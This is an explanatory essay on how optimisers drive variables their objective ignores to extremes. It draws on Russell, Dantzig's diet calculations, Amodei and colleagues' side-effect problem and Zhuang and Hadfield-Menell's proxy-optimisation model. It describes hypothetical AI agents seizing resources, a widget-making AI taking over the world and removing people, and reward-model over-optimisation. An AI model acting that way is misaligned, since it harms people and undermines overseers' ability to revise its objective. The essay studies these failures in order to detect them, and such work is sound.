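# Detecting Variables That an Optimiser Pushes to Extremes Because Its Objective Ignores Them

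## Why an optimiser moves variables it ignores, and what it takes to notice

Optimisation is the search for the best available choice by some numerical standard. A haulier optimises when she looks for the shortest route, a factory manager when he plans production at the lowest cost, and an engineer when she adjusts an AI system to earn the highest score. The optimiser is whatever carries out the search, which may be a person, a computer program, or an AI agent. The standard seldom covers everything the choice affects, and problems arise in the effects it leaves out.

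Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave a much-quoted statement of that problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He argued that the instructions given to a system can themselves be a source of danger. He was commenting on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay on the website Edge, which located the danger in machinery that can do physical harm, whoever or whatever directs it. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective, the quantity it is set to maximise or minimise, depends on only k of them (k < n). The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad.

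A computer program that runs a greenhouse might affect ten quantities, including the weight of tomatoes picked, the water left in the well, the heat the pickers work in and the light that falls on the house next door. If the owner sets it to maximise only the weight of tomatoes, then n is ten and k is one, and on Russell's account some of the other nine quantities may well end up where the owner would never have put them. For instance, the well may run dry. A more capable program would not help, since it would only use up the water sooner. In a separate essay for Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, had worked hard on how to maximise an objective while treating the objective itself as given from outside.

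### Indifference is not enough

Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* defines an optimisation problem as finding the x that maximises f(x) subject to x ∈ S, where x is a list of n numbers, f is the objective and S contains the choices that the rules of the problem allow. Osborne calls S the constraint set; another common name is the feasible set. A constraint is a rule that narrows S, and a bound is an upper or lower limit on one variable. A solution is any point in S for which no other point in S gives a higher value of f. A problem can have many solutions, which matters for interpreting Russell.

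Leaving a variable out of the objective is not enough to send it to an extreme. If x and y can each take any value between 0 and 1, and the objective is x alone, the optimiser can reach the best possible score of 1 with y at 0, 1 or 0.37. Since y doesn't affect the score, the objective doesn't push it in either direction. The brightness of the display on the greenhouse control panel is a variable of this kind, because the program can set it but no setting grows more tomatoes.

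An optimiser pushes an ignored variable only if that variable is somehow connected to the score. The simplest connection is a shared resource. If we add the constraint x + y ≤ 1 to the problem above, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Well water behaves like y, because water left in the ground isn't used to grow tomatoes.

Moving the variable may also improve the score directly. If the shared resource is replaced with a rule that x can never exceed y, the best plan now sets y to 1, its upper bound. Tomatoes grow faster in warm air, up to a point, so the program heats the greenhouse beyond what the pickers can comfortably stand.

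A variable can also move incidentally, as a side effect of actions that raise the score. Lamps that lengthen the tomatoes' day also light up the neighbour's bedroom and keep him awake. Thick curtains are cheap and would solve his problem without affecting the harvest, whereas keeping the well full or the air cool would reduce it. The difference therefore matters to anyone who has to fix the problem. An incidental change also goes only as far as the useful action takes it, which may be far from any limit.

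*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a formal model to show when an agent's optimal plans include taking resources from regions it is indifferent to. The model divides a universe into regions, each with its own state, and the agent's utility is the sum of one term per region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays constant whatever happens there. Suppose the agent could extract resources from such a region with no lasting loss and without disturbing an optimal plan for the rest of the universe. By the first theorem, at least one optimal plan then includes the extraction, though others may leave the region alone. By the second, every optimal plan interferes with the region if the extracted resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them.

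Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough the interference can be. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit either way. Its score counts the 1s in every region except one. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s in total as the ignored region has bits, every optimal plan burns all the ignored region's bits, or all but one, because each burnt bit provides the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region that counts. Giving the ignored region a small weight in the score may not protect it. A third theorem shows that the same interference occurs if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the agent's score could lose in that region.

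These proofs assume an agent that finds the best plan without error, in a world that divides cleanly into parts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model cannot be used to predict when a system with limited computing power would begin to act this way. The theorems therefore show where the push comes from, but not how strong it would be in any actual program.

### Two meanings of "extreme"

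So far, "extreme" has mostly meant at a bound of the feasible set, as when the well is empty or y is at 0, its lower limit. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes Russell and makes a stronger claim than he did. It cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming to argue that the result is certain whenever the objective is linear and the feasible set is a convex polygon (one without dents).

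The theorem promises less than that. It guarantees that one of the best points is a corner of the feasible set, and a corner need not be an extreme for every variable. Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and maximise the second coordinate. The answer is the corner (1, 1), where the ignored first coordinate equals 1, exactly halfway between the lowest and highest values it can take. And where the ignored variable has no connection with the score, as in the square with x and y between 0 and 1, two corners are among the best points but so is everything on the edge between them. Russell's "often" was the safer word. (Theorists have since found conditions under which omitted variables do fall all the way to their minimum, and some critics doubt that even "often" suits present-day AI.)

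"Extreme" can also mean far outside the range anyone has seen before, whether or not a hard limit is near. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses the word in roughly this way. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15, new inventions 30, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world 10^60. If the AI is told to make as many as possible, its best option is to take over the world. Telling it to make 15 looks harmless, because efficient methods already produce that many.

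But suppose that output varies by chance, and that the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets made. The expected score then works out as

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average output and var(v) its variance, a measure of how widely output scatters around that average. Ordinary good management gets the average right. To squeeze the scatter towards zero, the AI would do better with a great deal of spare capacity, control over its suppliers and nobody around who might interrupt production. So v can stay at an unremarkable 15 while other quantities, which no one thought to mention, move a long way from normal. The story about removing people assumes an AI with the power to do it. The algebra needs no such assumption, and it applies to any optimiser with a target to hit in an uncertain world.

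The two meanings require different evidence for detection. Checking whether a variable has reached a bound requires knowing the bound, while checking whether it has left its usual range requires a record of that range, which often nobody has kept.

### The problem of the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the standard statement of the difficulty in AI research. It lists avoiding negative side effects as one of five practical research problems. A side effect is a change the optimiser causes that was not part of the intended result. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over.

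The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. An objective about one aspect of a large environment therefore implies indifference to the other aspects, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. The reward for moving the box is a proxy objective, which stands in for true utility but covers only part of it. True utility is how good the outcome is for the people concerned, counting everything they care about.

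An optimiser's score does not reflect damage to variables that its objective ignores. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) observes that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop a system from finishing its task, but they usually don't interfere with the task. It describes a self-driving car, carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, that performs perfectly on travel time while driving through puddles at full speed and soaking people on the pavement.

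### Three questions for any check

To catch the soaked pedestrian or the broken vase, we have to check whether the variable is represented at all, whether it has moved from some baseline, and whether anyone minds the change.

Representation comes first because the other steps depend on it. An omitted variable is one that the optimiser's choices affect but its objective does not include. The water level in the well is an omitted variable, and the owner can still measure it with a gauge. An unmodelled variable is missing from the description of the world that the optimiser or the auditor uses. For example, the greenhouse lamps might draw moths away from a nearby meadow, so that the flowers there set less seed. Nobody will measure or record that effect until someone thinks of it.

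The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Constraints* begins its definition of an optimisation problem with a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. A person or program has to choose that set, and any variable left out cannot appear in the constraints or the results. A longer list helps, but it will never be complete. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent which is part of its environment has to rely on models that fit inside that environment, so it cannot represent every detail. A human auditor has the same limitation, but it is useful that the auditor's list can differ from the optimiser's. For example, the car's model may contain nothing about wet clothes, while any passer-by would list them at once.

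Whether a variable has moved depends on the baseline, the state of the world against which one measures the change. If the baseline is the starting state, such as the well's level in May, the program gets blamed for any drop caused by a dry summer. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a comparison with what would have happened had the system stayed passive. This separates the program's effects from the weather's, but it requires estimating a history that never took place. It also isn't always clear what staying passive would mean. A robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may do more harm than one that carries on. The answer also depends on how one describes the world. A spinning fan is constantly changing if one records the position of its blades, but not if one records only that it is on.

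Even when the variable is on the list and has plainly moved, someone needs a reason to object. Amodei and colleagues write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They still see reason for suspicion, because the existing state of things may reflect what people prefer, which would make disruptions harmful on average. But that average is weak evidence about a particular case, and more data about the change will not settle whether it is harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that registers the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome. People also differ in what they will tolerate, and a system's users may live quite differently from the team that built it.

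### Before, during and after

A check can take place before, during or after optimisation. Beforehand, someone can read the objective and constraints and look for other quantities that share a resource with the score, would raise it if they moved, or could be affected by the actions that raise it. Adding a bound is easiest at this stage, because nothing has broken yet. But this review covers only what is in the model, and a proxy that looks sound beforehand may fail later. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach because it normally uses bleach in proportion to the cleaning it gets done. Under strong optimisation, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain.

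A check during optimisation tracks both the score and the omitted variables as the optimisation pressure increases, so someone can stop the process when bleach use rises and the floors get no cleaner. This works only if someone has chosen to measure how clean the floors are.

The most familiar form of audit is a planned check, after optimisation, of what the finished system does to quantities other than its objective. Once the system is in use, people affected by it can also report problems without needing to see the model, including problems with variables that no designer had listed. Their reports may be late or biased, and they come after the damage is done. Some damage can be repaired, as when an owner repaints a marked wall, but some is permanent, such as a broken vase. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on her floor for dust and caught it. According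 to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem emerged only after the machines had gone into use in Asia.

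## Dantzig's diet calculations and how to read a solution for missing limits

Some omissions make the optimiser's answer look absurd, so people notice them before they do any harm. This happened several times in a row to the mathematician George Dantzig when he tried to compute his own diet in the early 1950s. In 1947 he had devised the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear programmes, which are optimisation problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. For food, this means that twice the amount supplies twice the calories, twice the protein and so on.

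The first large test of the method was also a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had asked how cheaply a person could meet nine nutritional requirements for a year by choosing among 77 foods. As Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), nine clerks with hand-operated calculators took about 120 man-days to find the answer, $39.69 in 1939 prices. Stigler had used a shortcut and come within 24 cents of it. The low-cost diets that dieticians recommended were two or three times as expensive. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Stigler's remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," and his explanation that the dieticians allowed for taste, variety and prestige, which he had deliberately left out.

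### Four menus

Dantzig did intend to eat the diet he calculated. He had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor had told him to lose weight. He limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day and dropped cost from the objective. Because dieting makes people hungry, he chose to maximise the feeling of being full, and he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. He had data on over 500 foods punched into cards for RAND's IBM 701 computer. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought it was crazy for Dantzig to follow the diet himself, because they solved models for other people to follow.

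Dantzig's wife Anne found the first menu weird but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig found that his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all its weight counted as filling. The table must also have given it very few calories, since 500 gallons would fit within the 1,500-calorie limit only if each gallon had 3 calories or less. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

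The next day's menu looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes. The following morning Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water and spat out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to consume too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. By his account, upper bounds on variables in linear programming began this way.

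The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital after eating that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls at most. He added a bound on bran, and the computer produced almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne then ended the exercise and wrote her own diet, using some good ideas from the menus. Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

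Dantzig published the story almost forty years later and told it for laughs, so the round quantities deserve some caution. But the pattern is what one should expect from his objective. Only the vinegar result depended on faulty data. Bouillon cubes would have scored well even with accurate data, because the salt in them has weight but no water or calories, so his formula counted it as filling without adding to the calorie total.

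### Why the answer lies at a corner

The mathematics of linear programmes also tends to produce lopsided menus. Take any diet that satisfies the constraints and change it gradually, say by swapping bread for beans at a fixed rate. Because the objective is linear, fullness either rises steadily in one direction and falls in the other, or stays the same in both. We can therefore move in at least one direction without lowering fullness until we reach a constraint. We can then repeat the argument, moving only along the constraints we have reached, until we reach another. Each new constraint removes some freedom of movement, and when none remains the diet is at a corner of the feasible set. Fullness never falls along the way, so if a best diet exists, at least one best diet is at a corner.

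At a corner, 77 constraints must hold exactly to fix the amounts of 77 foods. Stigler's problem had only nine nutritional requirements, so at least 68 of those constraints must be the ones that prevent negative amounts of food. At least 68 foods are therefore at zero. Stigler's answer for 1939 used five foods: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Conversable Economist reports that he noted a slightly higher cost would buy much more variety. Because his objective gave variety no value, a more varied diet that cost even slightly more could not be the solution.

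A diet of two foods is small enough to solve by hand. Let b be the number of portions of bread, at 100 kcal each, and c the number of bouillon cubes, at 10 kcal each (a kcal is what dieters call a calorie). One portion of bread or one cube adds one unit of fullness. The problem is to

maximise b + c, subject to 100b + 10c ≤ 1,500, b ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0.

The feasible set is a triangle. At its corners, eating nothing gives a fullness of 0, eating 15 portions of bread gives 15, and eating 150 cubes gives 150. The best diet is therefore 150 cubes and no bread. Salt is an unmodelled variable, so the solution includes no amount for it.

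Adding Dantzig's cap, c ≤ 3, cuts off most of the triangle and leaves a four-sided figure, whose best corner is 3 cubes and 14.7 portions of bread. The cubes use 30 kcal, the bread uses the other 1,470, and fullness drops to 17.7.

### Pressure on a bound

A reader who saw only the second menu would see nothing odd in three bouillon cubes. The computer can also report the cap's shadow price, which shows how much depends on the cap. A constraint's shadow price is the improvement in the best score from relaxing it by one unit. If we raise the cap to four, the extra cube adds 1 unit of fullness, but its 10 kcal have to come out of the bread, which reduces fullness by 0.1. The shadow price is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and fullness rises to 18.6.

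LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter from an optimisation software company, applies the same arithmetic to a factory that might start making video recorders. Each recorder would bring in $47 but use one unit of a production capacity with a shadow price of $5 and three units of labour at $15 each. Those resources are worth $50 in their present use, so each recorder would lose the factory $3. The same calculation strongly favours adding a bouillon cube, which is worth 1 and uses up calories worth 0.1.

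The shadow price of 0.9 is a sign that the optimiser would still use more cubes if the cap allowed it. The cap limits the cubes without making them less attractive, and in this example the shadow price stays at 0.9 for every additional cube up to the 150th. If someone raised the cap to 50, the next menu would contain 50 cubes. Bounds like this one need the best justification, because the answer changes most when they are wrong. Dantzig's only stated reason for choosing three is that he couldn't swallow four in one cup.

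A positive shadow price doesn't show that anything is wrong, though. The calorie limit has one too, since one more kcal would allow another hundredth of a portion of bread. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* works out the cheapest menu of corn, milk and wheat bread with limits on the number of servings. Milk and bread end up at their upper bounds with non-zero shadow prices, while corn lies between its bounds and has a price of zero, but nobody would call that menu dangerous. The prices show which limits restrict the optimiser, and a person still has to ask what else increases along with the food.

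Adding a bound on one variable can also push another to an extreme. Suppose we add bran to the two-food diet, with one unit of fullness per 20 kcal portion. With the cubes capped at 3, the remaining 1,470 kcal all go to bran, which makes 73.5 portions and leaves no bread in the diet. If we then cap the bran, the remaining calories go to the food with the next most fullness per kcal, as they did when molasses appeared on Dantzig's menu.

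When calories are the only limit, the optimiser takes foods in order of fullness per kcal, so a modeller can sort the list by that ratio and check the top twenty entries before solving anything. Dantzig's nutritional requirements would have complicated the order somewhat, but a sorted list would probably still have shown him the vinegar, the bouillon and the bran on the first evening. He could also have limited the total salt from all foods, which would have covered the bouillon cubes and every salty substitute for them. To do that, he would have had to think of salt beforehand and have data on the salt in each food.

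### Checking a model before solving it

Engineers who optimise machine designs have a more systematic way to look for missing limits. In *Model Boundedness*, Papalambros and Wilde call leaving something out "the easiest and most common mistake" in modelling an optimisation problem. Before computing with any model, they recommend checking it with monotonicity analysis, a method they developed in the late 1970s.

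An objective is monotonic in a variable if it only rises, or only falls, as the variable increases. Some constraint must then limit the variable in the direction that improves the score, from above if more is better and from below if less is better. Without such a constraint, there is no best answer and the model is incomplete. To check for this, the modeller goes through the variables one at a time, notes which direction improves the score, and looks for a constraint that limits the variable in that direction. This takes no computing, because only the directions matter. If Dantzig's table had given vinegar no calories, and nothing else had limited it, he could have found the fault this way before putting the problem on a computer.

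A second principle covers variables that the objective leaves out, which are the ones Russell warned about. *Constraint activity for consumer control valve pressure losses*, an engineering report on a heating system, applies it to the pressure rise across a pump. If the constraints depend on such a variable monotonically, there are two possibilities. It may be irrelevant, in which case the modeller can delete it together with every constraint that contains it. Otherwise two active constraints must hold it in place, one from above and one from below. (A constraint is active when it is actually holding the solution back.)

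Williams and Cagan (1994), in *Activity Analysis*, use an example of Wilde's in which both principles apply. The task is to design the lightest hydraulic cylinder that delivers a required force. Its weight depends on its inside diameter and wall thickness, and the designer also sets a minimum thickness, a maximum pressure and a maximum stress in the wall. A narrower cylinder is always lighter, so something must stop the diameter from shrinking, and the force requirement does. A thinner wall is also lighter, so the thickness shrinks until it reaches its minimum or the wall reaches the stress limit.

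Pressure does not appear in the objective, but the optimiser still raises it, because a narrower and therefore lighter cylinder can deliver the same force at a higher pressure. The increase stops at the pressure limit or the stress limit, and with the values that Williams and Cagan chose, the best design runs at the maximum pressure. If the designer had forgotten both limits, monotonicity analysis would have revealed the omission, because no constraint would have bounded the pressure from above.

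The two-food diet passes the same check. Fullness always rises with the number of cubes, but the calorie limit caps them at 150. That is still far too much salt. A modeller can catch more of these problems by calculating where each variable would stop and asking whether anyone meant the constraint that stops it to limit that variable. Dantzig set the calorie limit to lose weight, and it limited his salt intake only by accident.

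Papalambros (1993), in *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, notes that early models often have solutions with as many active constraints as variables. He recommends identifying these solutions early so that the modeller can revise the model. The capped diet has such a solution, because the calorie limit of 1,500 and the cap of 3 together fix the amounts of its two foods. How sensible the menu is therefore depends on how sensible those two numbers are.

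Monotonicity analysis has other limits. Papalambros and Wilde caution that their arguments assume a best solution exists, which is not always easy to prove. The method also requires knowing which way each variable pushes the score. *Design Optimized*, a summary of their textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, notes that functions generated by simulations have no discernible mathematical properties of this kind. A modeller who can score a design only by simulating it may therefore have no reliable list of directions to check.

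### What the checks miss

None of these methods would have identified salt as the missing limit, because only constraints in the model have shadow prices, and monotonicity analysis examines only the variables that someone has written down. Dantzig discovered the problem because 200 bouillon cubes sounded ridiculous and four tasted of brine. The doctor's reply explains why the limit was missing. The requirements did not need to include a maximum because they were written for people who would stop eating salt of their own accord, but a computer working from the same requirements had no limit on how much salt it could put in the diet.

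Readers can recognise a missing limit this way only when the harmful answer looks strange. Suppose the two-food diet had no bouillon and each portion of bread contained a gram of salt. The best menu would be 15 portions of bread with 15 grams of salt, and a reader would probably think it dull but not suspect a missing limit on salt. Conversable Economist says more generally that optimisation results less vivid than Dantzig's can still be deeply flawed in ways that aren't obvious.

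The menu also has to be short enough to read and made of familiar things. Dantzig could read his out over the telephone, and Anne knew that eating two pounds of bran would be harmful. In a schedule that sets the flow through ten thousand pipes, a reader could easily miss a flow as absurd as the vinegar. Principles of Optimal Design describes understanding numerical results as "somewhat detective-like" and finds the diagnostic help in commercial software still rather limited. A computer can list every variable at a bound, with its shadow price, but the reader still has to know what value would be normal for each one.

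Dantzig's cycle of solving, inspecting and adding a bound has a weakness even when every menu is easy to read. Each round tests only one solution, so a missing limit stays hidden until the optimiser can improve its score by using that variable. Molasses had no upper bound on the first evening either, but the first menu couldn't reveal this because vinegar scored higher. The Dantzigs could therefore have learned from a sensible menu that it was safe to eat, but much less about what the computer would prescribe if the data or the calorie limit changed. (The next case includes a theorem about repeatedly revising an objective, under assumptions that did not hold for Dantzig's diet.) The Dantzigs could safely find faults one at a time, since rejecting a menu meant losing an evening and at worst tasting a mouthful of brine. Molasses was still on the menu when they stopped because Anne had lost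 patience.

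## A model of a recommender that sacrifices what its objective omits

Dantzig could reject a bad menu because he could see it was bad as soon as the computer printed it. Other omissions are harder to catch because the optimiser brings substantial benefits before it does any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and used it to work out when an optimiser that ignores some variables will leave people worse off.

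The paper's example is a recommender, a program that decides which videos, articles or posts each user sees. Its designers care about four things, which the paper calls attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions rather than just clicks), content diversity and community well-being. In general, people value L attributes and the proxy objective covers only J of them, where J < L. Here L is four and J is two. The designers include revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which takes some effort. They leave out diversity, which also takes effort to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

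True utility in this example is the sum of the four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the recommender cannot raise all four for ever. If A, B, C and D stand for the attributes in the order above, the limit is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because the attributes are squared, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resource than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. We also assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

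The general model keeps the main features of this example. True utility and resource use both rise whenever any attribute rises. The optimiser changes the world gradually. The only assumptions about its route are that every state along the way is feasible and that the proxy eventually gets as high as it can. The designers cannot predict anything else about its behaviour.

### An early check would pass

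Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the recommender begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being start high. Suppose they both start at 7, and revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, which uses exactly 100 units of the resource. Suppose also that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement quality together and lowers diversity and well-being together, always staying at the resource limit. The arithmetic is as follows.

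| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The recommender's first cuts to diversity raise true utility from 16 to 20, the highest value any feasible state can give. Raising revenue takes little of the resource when revenue is low, and a small cut in diversity frees a lot of it when diversity is high. Further cuts lower true utility, which is back to 16 by the time revenue and engagement quality reach 7. The last step is the worst trade, adding 0.14 to the proxy and taking 1.86 off true utility.

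An auditor who checked during the first half of this process would find that the recommender had made things better, even after measuring all four attributes and adding them up correctly. Someone who watched only the proxy would never see the turning point, because the proxy rises at every step. The only early sign is that diversity and well-being fall from the start, but they fall even while the trade is still worthwhile, so an auditor can't use their decline to decide when to intervene.

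Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same calculation for every possible pair of included attributes, and true utility ended below its starting level each time. The pattern is also familiar to developers of language models, many of whom train a chatbot to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human raters' preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this method, describes over-optimisation as the case where pursuing the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse." The chatbot's scores keep improving after its usefulness starts to decline. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, Neth notes that Gao and colleagues (2023) observed similar curves when they trained systems against a simplified reward model.

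*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion about an AI that knows its environment thoroughly and perfectly optimises a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. The paper gives conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about those wants. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, if an AI agent that writes software for an electricity grid acted at random, its changes would probably never be accepted, so it could do little damage. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. In the recommender, the corresponding limit would stop the optimiser when the proxy reaches 10. The designers could easily set the limit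 too high, since nothing special happens to the proxy at that point.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Diversity and well-being end at zero in the table. The first theorem shows that if the optimiser's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose the recommender settled with diversity still above zero. Every attribute uses some of the resource, so lowering diversity slightly would free some, which the recommender could use to increase revenue and raise the proxy. The proxy therefore wasn't at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the optimiser eventually maximises it. The same argument applies to well-being and any other attribute that the proxy leaves out.

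The proof works because all the attributes compete for the same resource. The brightness of the greenhouse's display panel and the warmth of its air do not compete with the tomatoes in this way, so the model would not cover them. The theorem therefore covers one of the ways an optimiser can push a variable it ignores, but does not show how common that way is.

Neth points out that the theorem's proof never uses the assumption that people value the included attributes, only that the proxy rewards them. The theorem therefore also covers an objective that people adopted only because it used to go along with something they wanted. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Research improves at first, but the staff have limited time, and eventually they publish many variations of the same paper. Originality and significance decline because they take up time that could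 go into another publication.

### How bad the final state can be

A state in which an omitted attribute is at its minimum may still be optimal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. Suppose that x and y can't be negative and can add up to at most 5, and that true utility is x + 2y. If the proxy is y alone, the optimiser sets y to 5 and x to 0. This also maximises true utility, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same share of the limit. If the proxy were x alone, true utility would be 5 instead of 10.

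Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. For a chosen level of true utility, however low, a state is acceptable if its true utility is at least that high. The first condition is that, for every choice of level, the acceptable states within the resource limit form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound. When both hold, an optimiser that drives the proxy towards its highest value ends up with true utility no higher than the chosen level.

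The proof resembles the previous one. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise an included one, provided the omitted attribute is above its lower bound. The new state has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. An optimiser that keeps improving the proxy must therefore reach an unacceptable state, whatever algorithm it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: if the compactness condition fails, some proxy and some route exist for which harm is not guaranteed.

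The recommender cannot illustrate unlimited damage, because its squared terms represent resource use only down to zero. Below zero they would rise again, so cutting diversity further would use up the resource. Neth gives a simpler example of how much depends on the lower bound. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally. The limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can be negative, and the proxy is happiness alone. The optimiser ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both began at 3, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, it has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth concludes that the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy makes things worse, because the lower bound may keep people from ending up worse off.

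If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to about 4.32, and true utility would end near −5.7. Beauty would fall by a further 10 units for an extra 0.07 of happiness. To judge how serious an omission could be, an auditor should therefore find out how far the omitted variable can fall. Comparing only the start and end can also mislead. Suppose beauty can fall only to 0 and both variables start at 2. The optimiser could first use the spare resource to raise happiness to 4, for a true utility of 6, and then sacrifice beauty to gain the last quarter of a unit of happiness. People would end slightly better off than they began, but much worse off than if someone had stopped the process when happiness reached 4.

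Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out every utility function with a worst possible level, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale true utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states, the optimiser still ends in the same bad state. Neth prefers to start from the best feasible states. If at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in each of them, then by the first theorem the optimiser cannot settle at any of them. An auditor can apply this test without putting a number on every harm. The best recommender has diversity and well-being at 5, so a recommender that ends with both at zero must be worse than the best one. The test doesn't show whether that recommender will be worse than the chronological ranking it replaced.

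### Deciding when to change the objective

Dantzig added a limit each time a menu went wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a way to revise an objective before the harm occurs, based on what they call sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the rate at which true utility rises with the attribute, divided by the rate at which the resource cost rises with it:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is true utility, C is the cost and sᵢ is the value of attribute i. In effect it measures how much good a little more of the resource would do if the optimiser spent it on that attribute. In the recommender, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to true utility and costs about twice the attribute's present value. So the sensitivity is 1 divided by twice that value.

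At the start, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to put the first pair in the proxy. When revenue reaches 3, the figures are 0.17 and 0.08. At 5, where true utility peaks, all four are 0.1. At 6 the order has reversed, with 0.08 for revenue and 0.13 for diversity. Because the gap narrows well before the peak, a designer who regularly recalculates the sensitivities can anticipate it. Watching true utility would not give this warning, because it is still rising.

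The third theorem turns this into a rule. The designer puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy and scores them with the true utility function, treating the omitted attributes as fixed at their present values. Any change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the present one. The designer lets the optimiser run for a short time, recalculates the sensitivities, and chooses the attributes again. Each step raises true utility, until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive and the rule gives no further guidance.

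The guarantee requires an efficient optimiser, one that gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of diversity to earn one extra cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case the designer could then do no better than switch the optimiser off immediately. The theorem also assumes that true utility and cost are smooth, that true utility has no increasing returns, and that costs don't fall as attributes rise.

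The optimiser must also not change the world faster than people can react. Suppose a designer checks the recommender when revenue and engagement quality are at 4. True utility is 19.7 and the sensitivities still favour the present proxy, so the designer sees no problem. If the next check comes when revenue and engagement quality are at 7, the gain has already disappeared. Nor must the optimiser interfere with people's ability to revise its objective.

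Even when all these conditions hold, the rule can stop before reaching the best state. If revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 3 and well-being is at 8.54, the three most sensitive attributes are equal and the guarantee no longer applies, though true utility is only 17.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one at each step can reach 20, but only if the optimiser keeps all the other attributes fixed. Research on impact measures tries to approximate this condition.

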